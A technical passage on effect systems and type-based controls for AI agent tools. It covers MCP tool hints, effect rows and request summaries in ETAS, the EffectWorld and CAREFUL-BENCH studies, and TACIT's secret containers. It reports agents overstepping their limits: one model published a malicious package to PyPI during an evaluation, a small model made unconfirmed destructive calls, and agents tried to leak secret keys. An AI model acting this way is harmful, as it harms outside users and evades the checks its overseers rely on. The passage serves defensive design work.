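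**Effect operators** are Holdermans and Hage's solution for functions like `prepare`. One could try giving `f` a polymorphic type of its own, `∀ x. (() -> text ! x) -> text ! x`, and then `retry3` would produce exact rows. But the type would shut out any tool that adds an effect, for instance one that asks the user first. An operator `F` describes how the tool's effects depend on its action's effects, whatever that dependence is:

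`prepare : ∀ F. (∀ x. (() -> text ! x) -> text ! F(x)) -> (() -> text ! F({file_read})) ! F({net})`

For `retry3`, `F(x)` is `x`, so the call has the row `{net}` and the returned function has `{file_read}`. For a tool that asks first, `F(x)` is `{ask} ∪ x`, and both rows gain `ask`.

Holdermans and Hage proved their analysis sound and gave an inference algorithm that needs no effect annotations. The algorithm works because only the annotations are polymorphic in this way, while the ordinary types stay simple. Their operators can add effects but not remove them, so tools like `preview` would need an extension. The types are also hard to read, because even the type of the small function `h` has four quantifiers and a union of five parts. In *Higher ranked Exception Types*, Koot applies the idea to exceptions in a lazy language with lists, but only conjectures that inference remains decidable.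 In *Higher-Ranked Annotation Polymorphic Dependency Analysis*, Thorand and Hage (2020) extend the idea to a general dependency analysis and prove that analysis sound.

**Declared bounds at stage boundaries** don't make inference any better, but they stop its errors from spreading. A developer could divide the digest into three stages with closed rows:

```
gather   : () -> list<text> ! {mail_read}
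condense : list<text> -> text ! {infer}
store    : text -> () ! {file_write}
```

If a list inside `condense` gives a function a spurious `mail_send` label, and `condense` calls that function, the checker reports an error in `condense`, where the cause is. Without the bounds, the label would appear in the row of the whole pipeline, and the developer would have to search for its origin. Only texts pass between these stages, and a text has no latent effects, so a spurious label on a function can't pass from one stage to another.

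Leijen's web application is a working example. It uses closed rows to split the code between server and browser, and the messages between the two parts have ordinary types that both must respect. Somebody has to write the bounds and keep them narrow, because a developer who gets tired of errors and writes `outside` on every stage reintroduces the broad alias.

**Splitting the registry by phase** does something similar for a loop. The agent could use `list_mail`, `read_file` and `summarise` in the first phase, then `write_file` and `ask_user` in the second. The first phase's row is `{mail_read, file_read, infer}`, so a bound that forbids writing accepts it. In the illustrative calculation, splitting twenty tools into four phases of five reduces the expected share of labels in a row from 99% to 67%. The row for the whole session is as long as before, so splitting helps with a rule such as "no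 writing while the agent reads mail" but not with "no writing". The harness has to control the change of phase, because if the model controls it, the two registries amount to one. An agent that needs another message during the second phase either fails or has to return to the first, and each return weakens the separation.

**Checking each generated plan** is the only one of these remedies that gives an agent access to all seven tools and still produces a three-label row. The model writes `save_digest`, the checker infers its row, and the harness runs it if the row fits the bound. Similarly, when Zoghbi and colleagues audited the web library hyper, they had Cargo Scan assume the worst about every dependency but show them only the effects that hyper could reach. This left 17 of 30 packages to review. For the packages they had also audited in full, they read 12.4% of the code on average, down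 from 28.1%. They had less to read despite the more pessimistic assumptions because most of a library's functions are irrelevant to any one program that uses it.

However, a model has to write a plan before the plan runs, so it may include a branch in case a message contains a link, and that branch adds `net` to the row. The model can instead write a short plan that only reads the mail, then use the result to write the next one. Each plan then has a small row, but a series of plans can still cover all seven labels, just as the loop can. To rule out an effect for a whole session, a user has to apply the same bound to every plan in it.

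## How much an effect label says about a tool

Even a row without spurious labels can be uninformative, because a row is no finer than its labels. The assistant's `mail_send` is the same label for a note to a colleague and a note to a stranger. This plan will serve to compare four vocabularies, some coarser than the assistant's and one finer:

```
plan send_minutes():
  notes   = read_file("minutes/june.txt")
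  summary = summarise(notes)
  write_file("minutes/summary.txt", summary)
  send_mail(chair_of(notes), summary)
```

`chair_of` is a pure function that finds the chairperson's address in the notes.

### Yes-or-no hints

An MCP server can attach four hints to each tool, which the Model Context Protocol defines as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
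| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are worst-case values, so a tool without hints counts as destructive and open-world.

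The hints describe single tools, so a checker needs its own rule for plans. A cautious rule labels a plan read-only only if all its tools are read-only, and destructive or open-world if any tool is. Under this rule, `send_minutes` is destructive because `write_file` can overwrite a file, and open-world because the mail leaves the machine. A plan that fetches a web page and saves it to a file gets the same labels even though it sends no mail, because the combined hints don't show which tool each label came from.

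Idempotence doesn't carry over to a plan at all. Both writes here are idempotent:

```
write_file("old.txt", read_file("draft.txt"))
write_file("draft.txt", new_text)
```

The first run keeps the old draft in `old.txt`. A second run overwrites it with the new text, so the old draft is lost. A checker that has only the hints must therefore treat `retry` as unsafe for such a plan, even if every tool in it is safe to repeat.

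### Four levels

EffectWorld is a simulated set of office and shopping tools that Kovalenko and Redchych built to train and test small language models. Every tool has one of four levels:

- **Pure** tools compute a result from their arguments and touch no state.
- **Read** tools look at state without changing it.
- **Write** tools make changes that one can correct later.
- **Destructive** tools make changes that one can't take back, because they delete data, reach other people or move money.

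Sending an email is destructive on this scale because the recipients have read it. In MCP's terms, an email tool's author could call it non-destructive because it only adds a message to a mailbox.

Kovalenko and Redchych assign levels to individual calls. The obvious level for a whole plan is the highest level among its calls, which for `send_minutes` is destructive. This level doesn't show the file access or the model query, and a plan that empties the mailbox has the same level. A user who wants to allow the email has to allow the deletion too, because a declared bound can only be one of four values.

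The scale does have an advantage for general rules. The rule "ask before anything destructive" applies unchanged to a calendar and a shop, but a rule about named labels has to list the labels of both.

### Named labels

The assistant's own labels name a service and an action, as do those in ETAS, where Tan and colleagues give the function that applies a patch the row `![Approval.request, Repo.apply]`. The row of the plan `send_minutes` is the union of its tools' labels, `{file_read, infer, file_write, mail_send}`. If the plan doesn't fit a bound, the error can name the label responsible.

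Named labels also let a checker look for dangerous combinations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with `mail_read` and `mail_send` has all three, since anyone can send mail to the mailbox. The four hints can't reliably identify this combination because none of them marks private data. For example, a tool that reads the user's mail and one that reads a public timetable may both be marked read-only and open-world.

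A harness can convert named labels to levels with a table that lists, for example, `mail_send` as destructive and `file_read` as read. It can't recover the names from the levels, so it makes sense to store the names and compute the levels where a general rule uses them.

### Labels with arguments

EffectWorld tools also have footprints, which are patterns for the resources that a call reads and writes. The tool `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call for event 7 has the footprint `event:7`. The tool `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning all events. The analysis puts a wildcard in place of any argument whose value is unknown.

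For the mail assistant, this gives labels such as `file_read("minutes/june.txt")`. Both paths in `send_minutes` are in the program text, so the checker can include them in the row. But the address comes from the contents of a file, so the last label is `mail_send(*)`, which is no more informative than `mail_send`.

| Vocabulary | Description of `send_minutes` | Another plan with the same description |
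|---|---|---|
| Hints | not read-only, destructive, not idempotent, open-world | saves a web page to a file |
| Levels | destructive | empties the mailbox |
| Named labels | `{file_read, infer, file_write, mail_send}` | mails a summary of a private file to a stranger |
| Labels with arguments | `{file_read("minutes/june.txt"), infer, file_write("minutes/summary.txt"), mail_send(*)}` | mails the summary of the minutes to a stranger |

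Callbacks produce wildcards even when the plan's text contains every value. In `each(addresses, invite)`, the callback `invite` has the effect `mail_send(a)`, where `a` is its parameter. As with the folder handle, `a` can't appear in a type outside its scope. Unless the checker also tracks the contents of lists, the plan's row therefore contains `mail_send(*)`, even if the line before the call lists three colleagues' addresses.

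A label with a broader argument is more likely to stay valid when tools are composed. For example, a tool that rejects every path outside the `minutes` folder can have the label `file_read("minutes/*")` whatever file name the plan computes, because the tool checks the name at run time. Similarly, a mail tool restricted to the team's addresses could have the label `mail_send(team)`, and `each` would preserve it.

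Alternatively, the harness can wait for the argument. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that an MCP client send a tool's intended arguments to the server and get back more specific metadata before making the call. This would help a harness that decides on one call at a time, but not a checker that has to accept or reject a whole plan before any of it runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026 lists the proposal as a draft. It also lists as an open question whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

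### What footprints let a checker decide

Footprints work like Lucassen and Gifford's memory regions, in that two calls conflict only if one writes what the other uses. Updating event 7 and updating event 9 don't conflict, so EffectWorld can run them in the same turn. If the second event's number is unknown, the second call's footprint is `event:*`, which overlaps `event:7`, so the calls have to stay in order.

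Kovalenko and Redchych's optimiser also uses footprints and the flow of results between calls to find calls that an agent didn't need to make. A read is redundant if it repeats an earlier one and nothing has written to the resource in between. A read is dead if neither a later call nor the answer uses its result. The optimiser can also replace several calls with one call to a batch tool, such as one that completes five tasks at once. Deliberately wasteful solutions to the test tasks averaged 4.52 calls, while optimal ones averaged 2.11. The optimiser reduced every wasteful solution to the optimal number of calls.

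It accepts a change only if replaying the shortened record leads to the same final state with no new errors. This confirms the change only for the recorded starting state.

Footprints also support a safety check that an agent has read a resource before changing it. For this check, the footprint `event:*` is ambiguous, because it can mean all events or one unknown event. `find_events` reads all events, so a later change to event 7 is fine. A call that reads one event with an unknown number would have the same footprint, but it may have read event 9. Conflict checks are unaffected, since they must assume an overlap either way. EffectWorld's verifier examines records of finished runs, in which the arguments are known, but a checker that examines plans in advance would need a separate symbol for each meaning.

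### What tool authors declare

For most published tools, a checker has nothing finer to use than the four hints, and many tools don't have those. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, asked every remote server in the official MCP registry for its list of tools and received lists covering 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. One publisher, with 1,274 almost identically annotated servers, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on each.

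| Share of tools | All publishers | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

A destructive hint applies only if the tool isn't marked read-only, which is why few tools have one that applies. Including the largest publisher greatly raises the share of tools with hints but hardly changes the last two rows of the table. The table implies that about 14% of that publisher's tools have a destructive hint that applies and about 3% are marked destructive, which is similar to other publishers' tools.

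The 3.1% doesn't measure how many tools are destructive. Outside the largest publisher, authors marked 3.2% of tools as destructive, and another 47.2% have no hints and so count as destructive by default. At least half of these tools therefore count as destructive.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined servers that users install on their own machines. Of 400 drawn at random, 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints, compared with 26.0% in the census. Excluding the largest publisher raises the census figure to 47.2%, so that publisher accounts for much of the gap. The rest may reflect a difference between hosted and locally installed servers. Chance could also contribute, because every server in the draw that offered tools annotated either all of them or none, which makes the sample behave more like 194 observations than 2,766.

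Only 72 of the 194 servers annotated their tools. If a plan takes one tool from each of three of the 194 servers, chosen at random, all three tools have hints in about 5% of cases. Otherwise, at least one tool gets the default values, and under the cautious rule the whole plan does too.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, calculated what would happen if applications applied the defaults and asked the user about every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired destructive tools from the registry with 25 open-source applications. The change would reduce the share of pairs with no enforced approval from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that an automatic filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Missing labels would cause these extra prompts, and users who see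 too many may stop reading them.

The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools declared as read-only or non-destructive. Composition rules cannot correct a false label. The Model Context Protocol specification warns clients not to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers.

### Finding labels by running the tools

Some labels can also be determined by experiment. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, ran the 128 functions of a standard tool-use benchmark in simulators and compared the state before and after each call. They identified 79 reads and 49 writes, and the parts of the state that each write changed. Some results were surprising. For example, deleting a file is idempotent, because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but moving up one folder is not.

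Running a function doesn't show whether its effect is destructive, so two people and two language models judged that separately. They agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models classed overwriting a file as destructive and both people did not, while the opposite was true for removing an empty folder. The final list counts a write as destructive if any of the four did, which gives 24 destructive writes. Whether `write_file` should have the level "write" or "destructive" is therefore a policy decision, and using the named label `file_write` avoids that choice.

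### Showing the labels to a model

A model might behave more carefully if it could see the labels. In EffectWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B initially solved 53% of the office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without the user's consent in 498 tasks. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, it solved 99% and made no such calls. On shopping tools absent from its training, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but its unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask before using tools with particular names, rather than before destructive actions in general.

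They then repeated the training after writing each tool's level and idempotence into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld examples. Unconfirmed calls on the shopping tools fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Violations per task did not fall significantly, and the untrained model was still more careful. Because they made both changes together, the experiment can't show which one produced the small improvement.

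Another version learned from pairs of good and bad actions. It made only 5 unconfirmed calls, but its success on the shopping tasks was 17 points lower than that of a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone.

For CAREFUL-BENCH, Kovalenko and Redchych added MCP-style hints to the function descriptions for eight models, without further training. Accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, and no change was statistically significant. Destructive calls that the task didn't require became slightly less frequent for three models and more frequent for five. The models weren't told to use the hints, which might have helped. On this evidence, a harness should enforce its labels in code rather than rely on the model to follow them.

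## The order of actions, and actions a handler absorbs

Here are two plans for saving a digest:

```
plan ask_first(text):
  if ask_user("Save the digest?"):
    write_file("digest.txt", text)

plan write_first(text):
  write_file("digest.txt", text)
  ask_user("I have saved the digest. Is that all right?")
```

Both have the row `{ask, file_write}`, but only `ask_first` lets the user keep the old file. A union of labels is the same in either order, so no bound on the row can allow one plan and forbid the other. Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, calls such effect systems commutative. Java's checked exceptions are the best-known example, since a method's type lists the exceptions it may throw but not which could come first. Effect systems that keep track of the order are called "sequential".

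Rows also leave out the actions a handler absorbs. The tool `mute` silently drops mail, so the row of a plan inside it doesn't show that the plan tried to send any. ETAS addresses both problems with one addition to the function type.

### Request summaries

In ETAS, a function type has a row and a request summary, which describes the sequences of operations that the function may ask for. Tan and colleagues build summaries from a few forms, here with `|` for choice:

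```
1        no requests
ask      one request to ask the user
A ; B    the requests of A, then those of B
A | B    the requests of A or those of B
A*       the requests of A any number of times, possibly none
```

The summary follows the row in the type:

`write_file : (path, text) -> () ! {file_write} ▷ file_write`

The checker computes both in one pass:

| Program | Row | Summary |
|---|---|---|
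| A plain value | empty | `1` |
| One operation | its label | its label |
| Two steps in sequence | union of the rows | the summaries joined by `;` |
| The branches of a conditional | union of the rows | a choice between the summaries |
| A function call | the function's row | the function's summary |
| A handled expression | without the handled labels, plus those of the clauses | all its requests, plus those of the clauses |

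For `ask_first` this gives `ask ; (1 | file_write)`, because the write happens only after a yes. For `write_first` it gives `file_write ; ask`.

### Requests that outlast their handler

When a handler removes a label from the row, the request stays in the summary. For example, `mute(() -> invite(stranger))` has an empty row and the summary `1 | mail_send`. The summary includes `1` because the handler rule allows for clauses that end the callback early.

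Tan and colleagues give a case where this distinction would have mattered. Anthropic reported a cybersecurity evaluation in which the instructions for the model Claude Mythos 5 described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the package affected outside users. A rule against requests to publish applies whether or not the simulation works, so it also forbids harmless rehearsals. A developer who wants to see what a plan would write has to permit the request and rely on the effect row to show that nothing gets out.

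In ETAS, a handler clause may call `resume` at most once, as its last step, or return a final result and abandon the rest of the callback. `mute` and `confirm_writes` fit this pattern. `preview` doesn't fit because it adds a proposal to the result of `resume`, nor does the coin-flip handler, because it resumes twice.

Even with this restriction, the order of requests is hard to track through a handler. Gordon (2018), in *Sequential Effect Systems with Control Operators*, explains that control operators, which include exceptions and generators, can drop, repeat or reorder parts of a program. For example, if a loop throws an exception, what happened before the exception depends on which iteration threw it. ETAS uses a cautious approximation. If the callback's summary is `A` and the clauses' summary is `C`, the result contains every interleaving of `A` with `C*`, and every beginning of such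 an interleaving.

This can add sequences that never occur. Suppose a handler redirects outgoing mail to a file, so its clause for `send_mail` calls `write_file` and resumes. A plan running inside this handler asks the user and then sends a mail. Every completed run requests `ask`, `mail_send` and `file_write`, in that order. The summary has the correct labels, but it also includes the order `file_write, ask, mail_send`, which never occurs, because the rule allows the clause's write to fall anywhere.

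### Three outcomes for an ordering contract

An ordering contract states which requests must come before which. Tan and colleagues' example, `ApprovedApply`, requires an approval request before any request to apply a patch. With the mail assistant's labels it reads

`ApprovedApply = ask >> file_write`

The compiler turns this into a description of all permitted sequences:

`1 | ask ; (ask | file_write)*`

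So a plan may request nothing, or it may start with `ask` and continue with any mixture of the two. The contract forbids all other operations unless its author allows them with a clause such as `+mail_read`. Combining clauses can be confusing because `&` allows everything that either clause allows, not just the overlap. `+ask` alone allows only `ask`, and `+file_write` alone allows only `file_write`, but `+ask & +file_write` allows both.

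From the permitted sequences the compiler builds a monitor, a small machine that reads requests one at a time:

| Current state | After `ask` | After `file_write` |
|---|---|---|
| start | asked | rejected |
| asked | asked | asked |
| rejected | rejected | rejected |

Before the plan runs, the compiler works out which states the monitor could reach by the end of any sequence in the summary. A third plan completes the set of examples:

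```
plan save(text, urgent):
  if urgent then write_first(text) else ask_first(text)
```

| Plan | Possible sequences | Final states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_first` | `ask`, or `ask, file_write` | asked | proved |
| `write_first` | `file_write, ask` | rejected | compile error |
| `save` | all of these | asked or rejected | run-time monitor |

With a proof, the compiler can leave the monitor out, but `save` must run with the monitor. If `urgent` is true, the monitor ends the run with an error at the write request, before the file changes, but it doesn't undo anything the plan did earlier.

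A plan gets a compile error only if every sequence in its summary breaks the contract. A plan that writes a file without asking when `urgent` is true, and otherwise does nothing, has the summary `1 | file_write`. The contract permits the empty sequence, `1`, so the plan gets a monitor instead of an error. A harness that must guarantee compliance before a plan starts should therefore refuse plans that still need a monitor.

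The monitor examines a request before the runtime looks for a handler. This causes a problem for `confirm_writes`, because the tool's clause asks the user only after the callback requests `file_write`. Under `ApprovedApply`, unless the plan has already asked something, the monitor ends the run at the first write, before the user sees the question. A developer can avoid this by giving the callback a separate operation, such as `propose_write`, that the contract allows. The clause then asks the user and, after a yes, performs the real write.

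### A request for approval is not approval

This plan also satisfies `ApprovedApply`:

```
plan ask_and_ignore(text):
  ask_user("Save the digest?")
  write_file("digest.txt", text)
```

The plan's summary is `ask ; file_write`, so the compiler proves the contract, although the plan writes the file even if the user says no. The summary also records operations without their arguments, so one question covers all later writes, including writes to files the question didn't mention.

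ETAS leaves the rest to two other checks. The plan's own `if` tests the answer, as in `ask_first`. Then, before the host system carries out a request, it calls a function that receives the actual arguments and the history of the run and can check whether the user consented to this particular patch and path. Someone has to write that function for each harness, and the ordering contract doesn't help if they get it wrong.

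A system that checks calls only while the agent runs can use rules that depend on the user's answer, which a summary computed in advance can't contain. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), allows a proposed call if the run could still continue in a way that complies with its rules. Those rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to a tool's current state, so a rule could require that the user answered yes.

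ETAS contracts also can't require a later action, such as a log entry after every write, because every beginning of a permitted sequence must itself be permitted. A plan may therefore stop at any point.

### The soundness theorem

Suppose the checker gives a complete program the row `R` and the summary `A`. Tan and colleagues prove two things about every finite run:

- The requests so far are the beginning of some sequence in `A`. If the program has returned a value, they are a complete sequence in `A`.
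- Every operation that the host has carried out is in `R`.

The proof follows the run step by step. When two steps with summaries `A1` and `A2` run in sequence and the run is still in the first step, its requests so far are a prefix of some sequence in `A1`. Otherwise, they are a complete sequence from `A1` followed by a prefix of one from `A2`. In both cases, they are a prefix of a sequence in `A1 ; A2`.

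A further theorem states that the requests the runtime admits satisfy the contract, whether the compiler proved compliance or a monitor enforces it. Another states that a handled request stays in the record for the rest of the run, and that a handler can't make the host act without the usual checks.

The theorems assume that host functions report all their effects. They also assume complete mediation, meaning that every action on the outside world, including any by a tool that a model chooses, goes through an operation the runtime can observe.

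### A small evaluation

Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the 1,417-line part that decides whether to read a file or search the source code. They ran ten deterministic scenarios, with handlers supplying prepared model replies and tool results. Four finished normally, and six stopped with a refusal where they should have. All ten produced the expected request histories, which included 19 handled requests. With these handlers installed, the code needed only the console from its host, but its summary still listed the model, read and search requests.

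They also gave the compiler six small programs:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval, then patch | accepted |
| The same with a dry-run handler | accepted |
| Patch without approval | rejected |
| Approval after the patch | rejected |
| Write under a read-only contract, absorbed by a handler | rejected |
| Unhandled write in a function with an empty row | rejected |

An ordinary row check would have caught only the last fault. Catching the other three requires the request summary, so the test shows that the compiler uses the summaries and that they catch faults that a row check misses. For the absorbed write, the compiler did better than the formal rule, which always includes the empty sequence for handled code and so would have left this program to a monitor.

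Four faults are too few to estimate how many the compiler would miss. If it missed half of all such faults, it would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching four random ones, and the designers chose these four to exercise particular rules. None of the six programs has the mixed outcome of `save`. A separate Python model of the contract checker includes that outcome among its twelve test summaries. Its monitors gave the same result as a direct check of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons over 384 contracts, which is good evidence for the monitor construction. But nobody has measured how often the compiler can prove a contract for realistic plans instead of falling back on a monitor, which matters most to anyone who wants the answer before the plan starts.

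### Callbacks with fixed summaries

ETAS's core language has no row variables, and its summaries contain no variables. A generic function can receive a callback of unknown type and pass it on, but it can call the callback only if the callback has a function type with a fixed row and summary.

In a version of `each` written for `summarise`, the callback would have the summary `infer` and `each` itself would have the summary `infer*`. A library author can't write a separate version for every possible callback, because even one label allows infinitely many summaries: `infer`, `infer ; infer` and so on.

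The alternative is to assume the worst. Let `Any` stand for a choice among all seven operations. A callback parameter with the summary `Any*` accepts every callback, and the tool's row then has all seven labels, like that of `each_any`. The damage to an ordering contract depends on where the tool calls its callback:

```
ask_then(f):                     ask ; Any*
  ask_user("Continue?")
  f()

then_log(f):                     Any* ; file_write
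  f()
  write_file("log.txt", "done")
```

Suppose a contract allows every operation but requires `ask` before `file_write`. The compiler can prove that `ask_then` meets this contract whatever the callback does, because `ask_then` always asks first. For `then_log` the compiler needs a monitor, even if the only callback ever passed to it starts by asking the user. In that case the proof fails only because the compiler couldn't use the callback's own summary.

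### Order with variables

Earlier theory already had the missing variables. Skalka, Smith and Van Horn (2008), in *Types and trace effects of higher order programs*, infer polymorphic descriptions of the event sequences that a program may produce, then use a model checker, a tool that tests whether every described sequence has a given property. They prove that well-typed programs contain no check on the sequence of events that can fail at run time. In a system of this kind, with `s` for the callback's summary and the rows left out, `confirm_each` could have the type

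`confirm_each : ∀ a b s. (list<a>, a -> b ▷ s) -> list<b> ▷ (ask ; s)*`

With `invite` as the callback, the summary becomes `(ask ; mail_send)*`, which proves that a question precedes every mail. `then_log` would have the summary `s ; file_write`, where `s` is the callback's summary, so if the callback always asks, the summary would prove that a question precedes the file write.

Their descriptions also include recursion, which can express nesting. Suppose a tool opens a folder, may call itself on one subfolder, and then closes the folder. A recursive description can state that every open has a matching close. ETAS summaries can't express this for nesting of unlimited depth, because their forms describe only what a finite-state machine can recognise.

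Gordon generalises from particular systems to an algebra with operators for sequence (written ▷), choice and repetition. The same rules and a single proof of type safety then cover event sequences, locks and other ordered properties. The algebra also allows effect variables in the middle of a sequence. In Gordon's example, a function takes a lock, calls an unknown callback and releases the lock. Its effect is `R ▷ γ ▷ L`, where `R` stands for taking the lock, `γ` for the callback's effect and `L` for releasing the lock. The same type correctly describes the function with different callbacks. If the callback only computes something locally, the whole function is atomic, meaning that other threads can't observe it half-finished. If the callback takes and releases locks itself, the function is valid but no longer atomic.

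The variable delays some errors, though. Gordon's rules for locks reject a conditional if one branch takes a lock and the other doesn't. If the other branch calls an unknown callback, the checker can't decide until somebody supplies the callback, so a mistake by the tool's author can show up in a user's plan. Gordon's checker also accepts some polymorphic tools that no callback could ever satisfy, and reports the error only when someone tries to use one.

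Variables also don't help if the callback has no reliable summary. *Coverage Types for Resource-Based Policies* (2025), which describes functions in a similar way, makes the provider of a programming interface responsible for declaring the ordered effects of its functions, and assumes the declarations are reliable. Many published agent tools don't even have yes-or-no hints, so a checker would have to give them the summary `Any*`.

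### Loops

A summary can give the exact order of actions in a loop. If each round asks and then sends one mail, that summary is `(ask ; mail_send)*`. ETAS translates loops into recursive functions and checks the body against a summary supplied for the whole function. The summary is valid if it covers both stopping immediately and running one round followed by anything the summary allows. `(ask ; mail_send)*` is valid, but so is `Any*`, which doesn't let the compiler prove that a question precedes the mail.

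When a model picks from all seven tools, an accurate summary of the agent loop is close to `Any*`. `agent_loop` has the summary `(infer ; Any)* ; infer`, since it queries the model before each tool call and once more for the final answer. As with the loop's row, better inference can't make this summary more precise. The useful part of ETAS here is the monitor, which lets the model choose freely and stops the run only if the model requests a write too early.

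If the checker describes repetition with a star, it also discards the number of repetitions, so `retry(3, f)` and `retry(300, f)` have the same summary. ETAS contracts have clauses for allowing, forbidding and ordering requests but none for counting them, so a user can't set a limit of three mails in a contract.

More recent analyses can count actions. *Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (Nicola, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses monitors with numeric variables and infers how those variables relate to the program's own. In one example, an auction, each new bid wraps the previous refund function in another function, so recursion builds a chain of callbacks. The paper's tool, evDrift, proves that refunds come only after the auction closes and that there are always fewer refunds than bids. It verified 21 of 23 benchmark programs, while the four older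 tools in the comparison verified between 6 and 18.

evDrift verified the 13-line auction program in 2.7 seconds. Only one of the older tools could verify it, and that tool took 18.6 seconds. evDrift is fast enough to check a short plan before it runs, if somebody has written the monitor for the property and the analysis has the code of every callback.

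## Pure callbacks as a control on information flow

Request summaries add the order of actions to what an effect row records, but neither one shows where the data in a request came from. These two plans read the mailbox and then send one mail:

```
plan greet():
  messages = list_mail()
  send_mail(stranger, "Greetings from the team")

plan forward():
  messages = list_mail()
  send_mail(stranger, join(messages))
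```

Both plans have the row `{mail_read, mail_send}` and the summary `mail_read ; mail_send`. Labels with arguments don't distinguish them either, since both have `mail_send(stranger)`. A user who wants to allow `greet` has to allow `forward` too, although `forward` gives the whole mailbox to a stranger. The plans differ in their data flow, because the text from `list_mail` reaches `send_mail` only in `forward`.

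### A container for secrets

A restriction on callbacks can recover part of this difference. Suppose `list_mail` returns its result in a container of type `secret<list<text>>`, and a plan can work with the contents only through this tool:

`map_secret : ∀ a b. (secret<a>, a -> b ! {}) -> secret<b> ! {}`

The tool applies the callback to the contents and puts the result in a new container. `greet` ignores the contents, so it still passes the check. `forward` now contains a type error, because `join` expects a list and not a container. Its author could try two repairs:

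```
map_secret(messages, join)
map_secret(messages, m -> send_mail(stranger, join(m)))
```

The checker accepts the first, but the result is a `secret<text>`, which `send_mail` doesn't take. It rejects the second because the callback has the row `{mail_send}` and `map_secret` requires `{}`.

This is the opposite of the choice made for `each`. With a row variable, `map_secret` would have the type `∀ a b e. (secret<a>, a -> b ! e) -> secret<b> ! e`, and the second repair would be legal. The plan would again have the same row as `greet`, and the container would provide no protection.

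Forbidding `mail_send` in the callback isn't enough, because `net` can also carry data out, even though fetching a page looks like reading. The callback can put a secret in the page's URL. A label such as `file_read` may well be harmless here, but requiring an empty row means the tool's author doesn't have to judge each label.

The container also protects against plans that act on a secret without copying it. A plan can use `map_secret` to check whether the mailbox holds more than twenty messages, but it can't branch on the result, because the result is a `secret<bool>` and `if` needs a plain `bool`. However, the checker also rejects harmless plans, such as `digest`, which branches on this condition, and a plan that mails a colleague the number of unread messages.

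### TACIT and the `Classified` type

Odersky and colleagues apply this rule in their tool server for agents, which they call TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). TACIT runs an agent's Scala 3 snippet only if it compiles with capture checking. An administrator marks some paths as secret. Reading a file there returns a `Classified[String]` instead of a `String`, and the agent's code can work on the text with this method:

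```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The arrow in `T -> U` stands for functions with an empty capture set. In the paper's design, the `reveal` method returns the contents but requires a capability that the agent lacks.

In one benchmark run, an agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`. Printing requires an input/output capability, so the compiler found that capability in the callback's capture set and reported that it "cannot flow into capture set {}". In another run, the callback tried to write the secret text to an open file, and the compiler found the file, `outFile`, in the callback's capture set. A callback can't open a new file or network connection either, because the functions that grant that access also require the input/output capability.

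### The safe subset of Scala

Full Scala has features that can stop the compiler from tracking a capability. For example, a programmer could cast the callback that captures `outFile` to `String -> Unit`, and `map` would then accept it. Agents therefore have to write in a subset of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode*, the official description of this subset, bans unchecked casts, run-time reflection and annotations that switch off checks. It also requires the compiler to track changes to variables, which stops a callback from copying a secret into a variable outside the callback.

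Code in safe mode may use a global library object only if the library's author compiled it in safe mode or marked it `@assumeSafe`, which the compiler accepts without checking. One example from Scala is a mail function that shows the user each mail and sends it only if the user approves. The agent can call this function but not the unrestricted mailer behind it. If the library's author left out the approval step, the agent's code would still compile.

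Safe mode allows exceptions because a division by zero or a stack overflow can happen almost anywhere, and tracking them all would be impractical. But an exception thrown inside a callback could leak a secret in its message. TACIT handles this at run time by using Scala's `Try` to turn exceptions into ordinary values, which can go into a `Classified` container. Pham and colleagues found that the earlier type of `Try` was unsound, so even standard library types can be wrong.

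The first public version of TACIT used a validator to search each snippet for forbidden patterns, instead of relying on the compiler for all this (lampepfl's *TACIT*, project page, March 2026). This search misses any dangerous pattern that nobody thought to include. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a later version of the page in a directory of MCP servers, lists an option that adds the compiler's own safe mode by default. Safe mode is still experimental.

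### A trusted model for secret text

Pure callbacks can trim, count or search a text, but agents mostly use a language model to make sense of text. Under the rule above, the mail assistant couldn't summarise a secret message, because `summarise` has the label `infer`.

TACIT therefore uses a second model that the user trusts with secrets. The function `chat` sends a `Classified[String]` to this model and returns the reply as another `Classified[String]`. In Odersky and colleagues' example, an agent must summarise the changes between versions of confidential contracts. Its code combines the documents in one container, compares them in a pure callback, has the trusted model summarise the differences and writes the summary to a file. The cloud model that wrote the code receives neither the contracts nor the summary.

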